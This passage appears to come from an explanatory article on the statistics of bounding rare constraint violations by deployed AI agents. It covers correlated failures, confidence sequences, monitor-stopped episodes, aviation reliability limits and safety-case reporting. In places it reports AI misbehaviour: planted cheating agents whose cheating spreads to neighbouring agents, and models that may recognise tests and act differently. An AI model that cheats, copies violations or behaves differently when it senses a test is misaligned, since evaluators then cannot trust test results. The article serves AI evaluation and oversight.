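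The expected number of episodes with a violation is the number of episodes times their average violation probability, whether or not the episodes are independent. With 10,000 episodes a day and an average probability of 0.1%, the expected number is ten a day. If the episodes are independent, the daily count will be between 4 and 17 on about 39 days out of 40. But the average could also be 0.1% if a bad entry in the shared memory caused violations in 1,000 episodes on one day in 100, and there were none on the other 99 days. A company would then have a 74% chance of seeing no violations in its first month.

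The average has to come from agents that work as they will in deployment, because testing them one at a time misses violations they copy from each other. If each violation leads to m further ones on average, and m is below 1, the total is the number of original violations divided by 1 − m. For example, if m is 0.5, ten original violations a day become 20. If m is 1 or more, violations keep spreading until there are no more agents to see them.

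An evaluator can estimate m by planting a violation in the shared record and counting the copies, but the estimate may vary from task to task. Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents gave no warnings. On the second, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Most of the experiments started with a planted cheat, so they don't measure how often a first cheat would arise in deployment.

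Group tests also provide far fewer independent observations. Twelve networks contain 3,072 agents, slightly more than the 3,000 episodes in the inbox test. But even if no violations had occurred in any of the 12, the upper confidence bound on the chance that a network has at least one would have been 22%.

### Checking the count every day

Once the agent is in use, the company will want to update its estimate as results come in. But the ordinary bound is valid only if the data are checked once, at a time chosen in advance. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that the violation probability is below 0.1% and plans 3,000 episodes. The evaluator extends the test to about 4,750 episodes after one violation, 6,300 after two, 7,750 after three and 9,150 after four, and declares success as soon as the bound drops below 0.1%. Each bound on its own has only a 5% chance of being too low, but an agent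 with a true probability of 0.1% passes this test about 12% of the time, and would eventually pass if the number of extensions were unlimited.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each episode, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true probability. The evaluator can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason. Hultberg and colleagues trace such methods back to Darling and Robbins in 1967. *CELEUS* (2026) uses confidence sequences to evaluate language models with fewer test questions, and describes how to build one by betting.

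For every candidate value p, the monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against p. One simple strategy divides the money evenly among all the alternative values q between 0 and 1, and lets each portion grow by how much better q predicted the results than p did. After n episodes, of which k had a violation, the total is

money = ∫ q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) dq / [p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)],

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. As in the example of the slipping robot, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if p is the true probability. The monitor therefore discards every p against which the money has reached 20, and the values that remain form the interval.

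Allowing for frequent looks at the data makes the interval wider. After 3,000 clean episodes, this strategy gives an upper limit of 0.37%, compared with 0.1% for a single planned look. After a month of deployment, with 30 violations in 300,000 episodes, the upper limit is 0.022% instead of 0.014%. Betting more on small values of q would narrow the gap when violations are rare.

This method still assumes that every new episode has the same chance of a violation, whatever happened in the earlier ones. It doesn't account for copying between agents, and the company has to start a new sequence after each update.

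### Episodes that a monitor stops

When a monitor stops a suspicious episode, the evaluator can't see what the agent would have done next. Statisticians call this *censoring*. If the evaluator wants to estimate the risk of the agent and monitor together, a stopped episode counts as clean. To estimate the risk of the agent alone, for example because another customer will use it without the monitor, the evaluator has to allow for violations that the monitor prevented.

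Standard survival methods assume that censored episodes would have had the same hazard as those that continued. A good monitor breaks this assumption because it stops the most dangerous episodes. Suppose that out of 10,000 episodes, five contain a violation and the monitor stops another 200 before any violation. The agent's violation rate without the monitor could be anywhere from 0.05%, if none of those 200 would have led to a violation, to 2.05%, if all of them would have.

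Counting every stopped episode as a violation usually overestimates how often the agent would violate the constraint. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to stop coding agents that were going to fail their task, and it also stopped 13.64% of the runs that needed no intervention. To find out how many stops were necessary, the evaluator can let a random sample of stopped episodes continue in a sandbox. If 2 of 20 then violate the constraint, the best estimate of the agent's violation rate without the monitor is 0.25%, with a range of roughly 0.07% to 0.7% because the sample is small.

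### How low a failure rate testing can show

Aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be extremely improbable, which usually means a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this at 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected a popular workaround in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions' failure probabilities are multiplied. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that at such low rates would again take an impossible amount of testing. The same objection applies to multiplying the miss rates of an agent and a monitor based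 on similar models.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), approached the problem by asking what a period without failures allows someone to predict. If the evaluator had almost no prior information, such a period gives only about a 50% chance of an equally long one to follow. For the inbox agent, a uniform prior and n clean episodes give

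P(next m episodes are all clean) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After the 3,000-episode test, there is a 50% chance that the next 3,000 episodes are all clean, and a 23% chance that all 10,000 episodes on the first day are clean.

If each test episode takes ten minutes, the whole test lasts 500 hours and the upper bound is 0.6% per hour, six million times the aviation target. An unapproved deletion is much less serious than a plane crash, so a company may reasonably accept a higher rate. But for an agent that could do catastrophic damage, most of the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as limits on its permissions. Even a bound of one in a million per episode would require three million clean episodes, or 300 days of testing at 10,000 episodes a day.

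### Numbers in safety cases

Aviation and nuclear engineers combine test results with other evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses how AI researchers have adopted the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as a long-term goal and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

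Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its main claims in words. For example, it calls strong hidden capabilities in models "unlikely" and an unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". The second claim rests on four supporting claims, some graded "unlikely" and others "somewhat unlikely". A reader can't multiply these grades as an engineer multiplies failure rates. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

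After the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls this risk "low rather than very low", which could mean the risk is twice as high as before or a hundred times as high. The incidents don't provide a rate either. Anthropic found no others of similar severity among roughly 481 million transcripts, but Claude had no comparable opportunity in most of them, and all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner.

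Outside reviewers have also relied partly on deployment experience. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By Littlewood and Strigini's argument, a few weeks without an incident support a forecast of only a few more. They are even weaker evidence about a harm that a model would cause only in unusual circumstances.

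OpenAI has published numbers for more common problems. Before examining how GPT-5.4 behaved in live use, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new type of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of samples. They checked about 700,000 samples and found none. The threshold is based on the assumption that they would notice any type with at least ten cases in their audit. They warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

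### What an evaluator should report

To interpret a bound of 0.1%, readers need to know what the evaluator ran. The table lists the figures they need, with invented values for some details of the inbox test.

| Figure | Inbox test |
|---|---|
| Episodes, different jobs, episodes with a violation | 3,000; 3,000; 0 |
| Upper confidence bound and stopping rule | 0.10% at 95%; one look after 3,000 episodes |
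| Length of episodes | 200 steps; no evidence about later steps |
| Safety-critical opportunities | 8 deletions per episode on average |
| Share of violations that the judge detects | At least 90%, which raises the bound to 0.11% |
| Deployed jobs of kinds missing from the test | 2%, which adds 2 percentage points |
| Episodes that a model labels as tests | 60% in the test; 5% in live use |
| Episodes that a monitor stopped early | 0 |
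| What agents share in deployment | Model and system prompt, but no memory |
| Expected episodes with a violation at 10,000 a day | Up to 10 if deployment matches the test; up to 210 with the missing jobs |

The evaluator should also name the exact model version, system prompt, tools and permissions. They should state separately any bound that depends on an extra assumption, such as a bound of 0.5% for 1,000 steps, which assumes a constant hazard. If there is room for only one line, "no violations in 3,000 independent episodes of 200 steps" is more useful than "below 0.1%", because readers can calculate the bound themselves and see that the test did not go past 200 steps.
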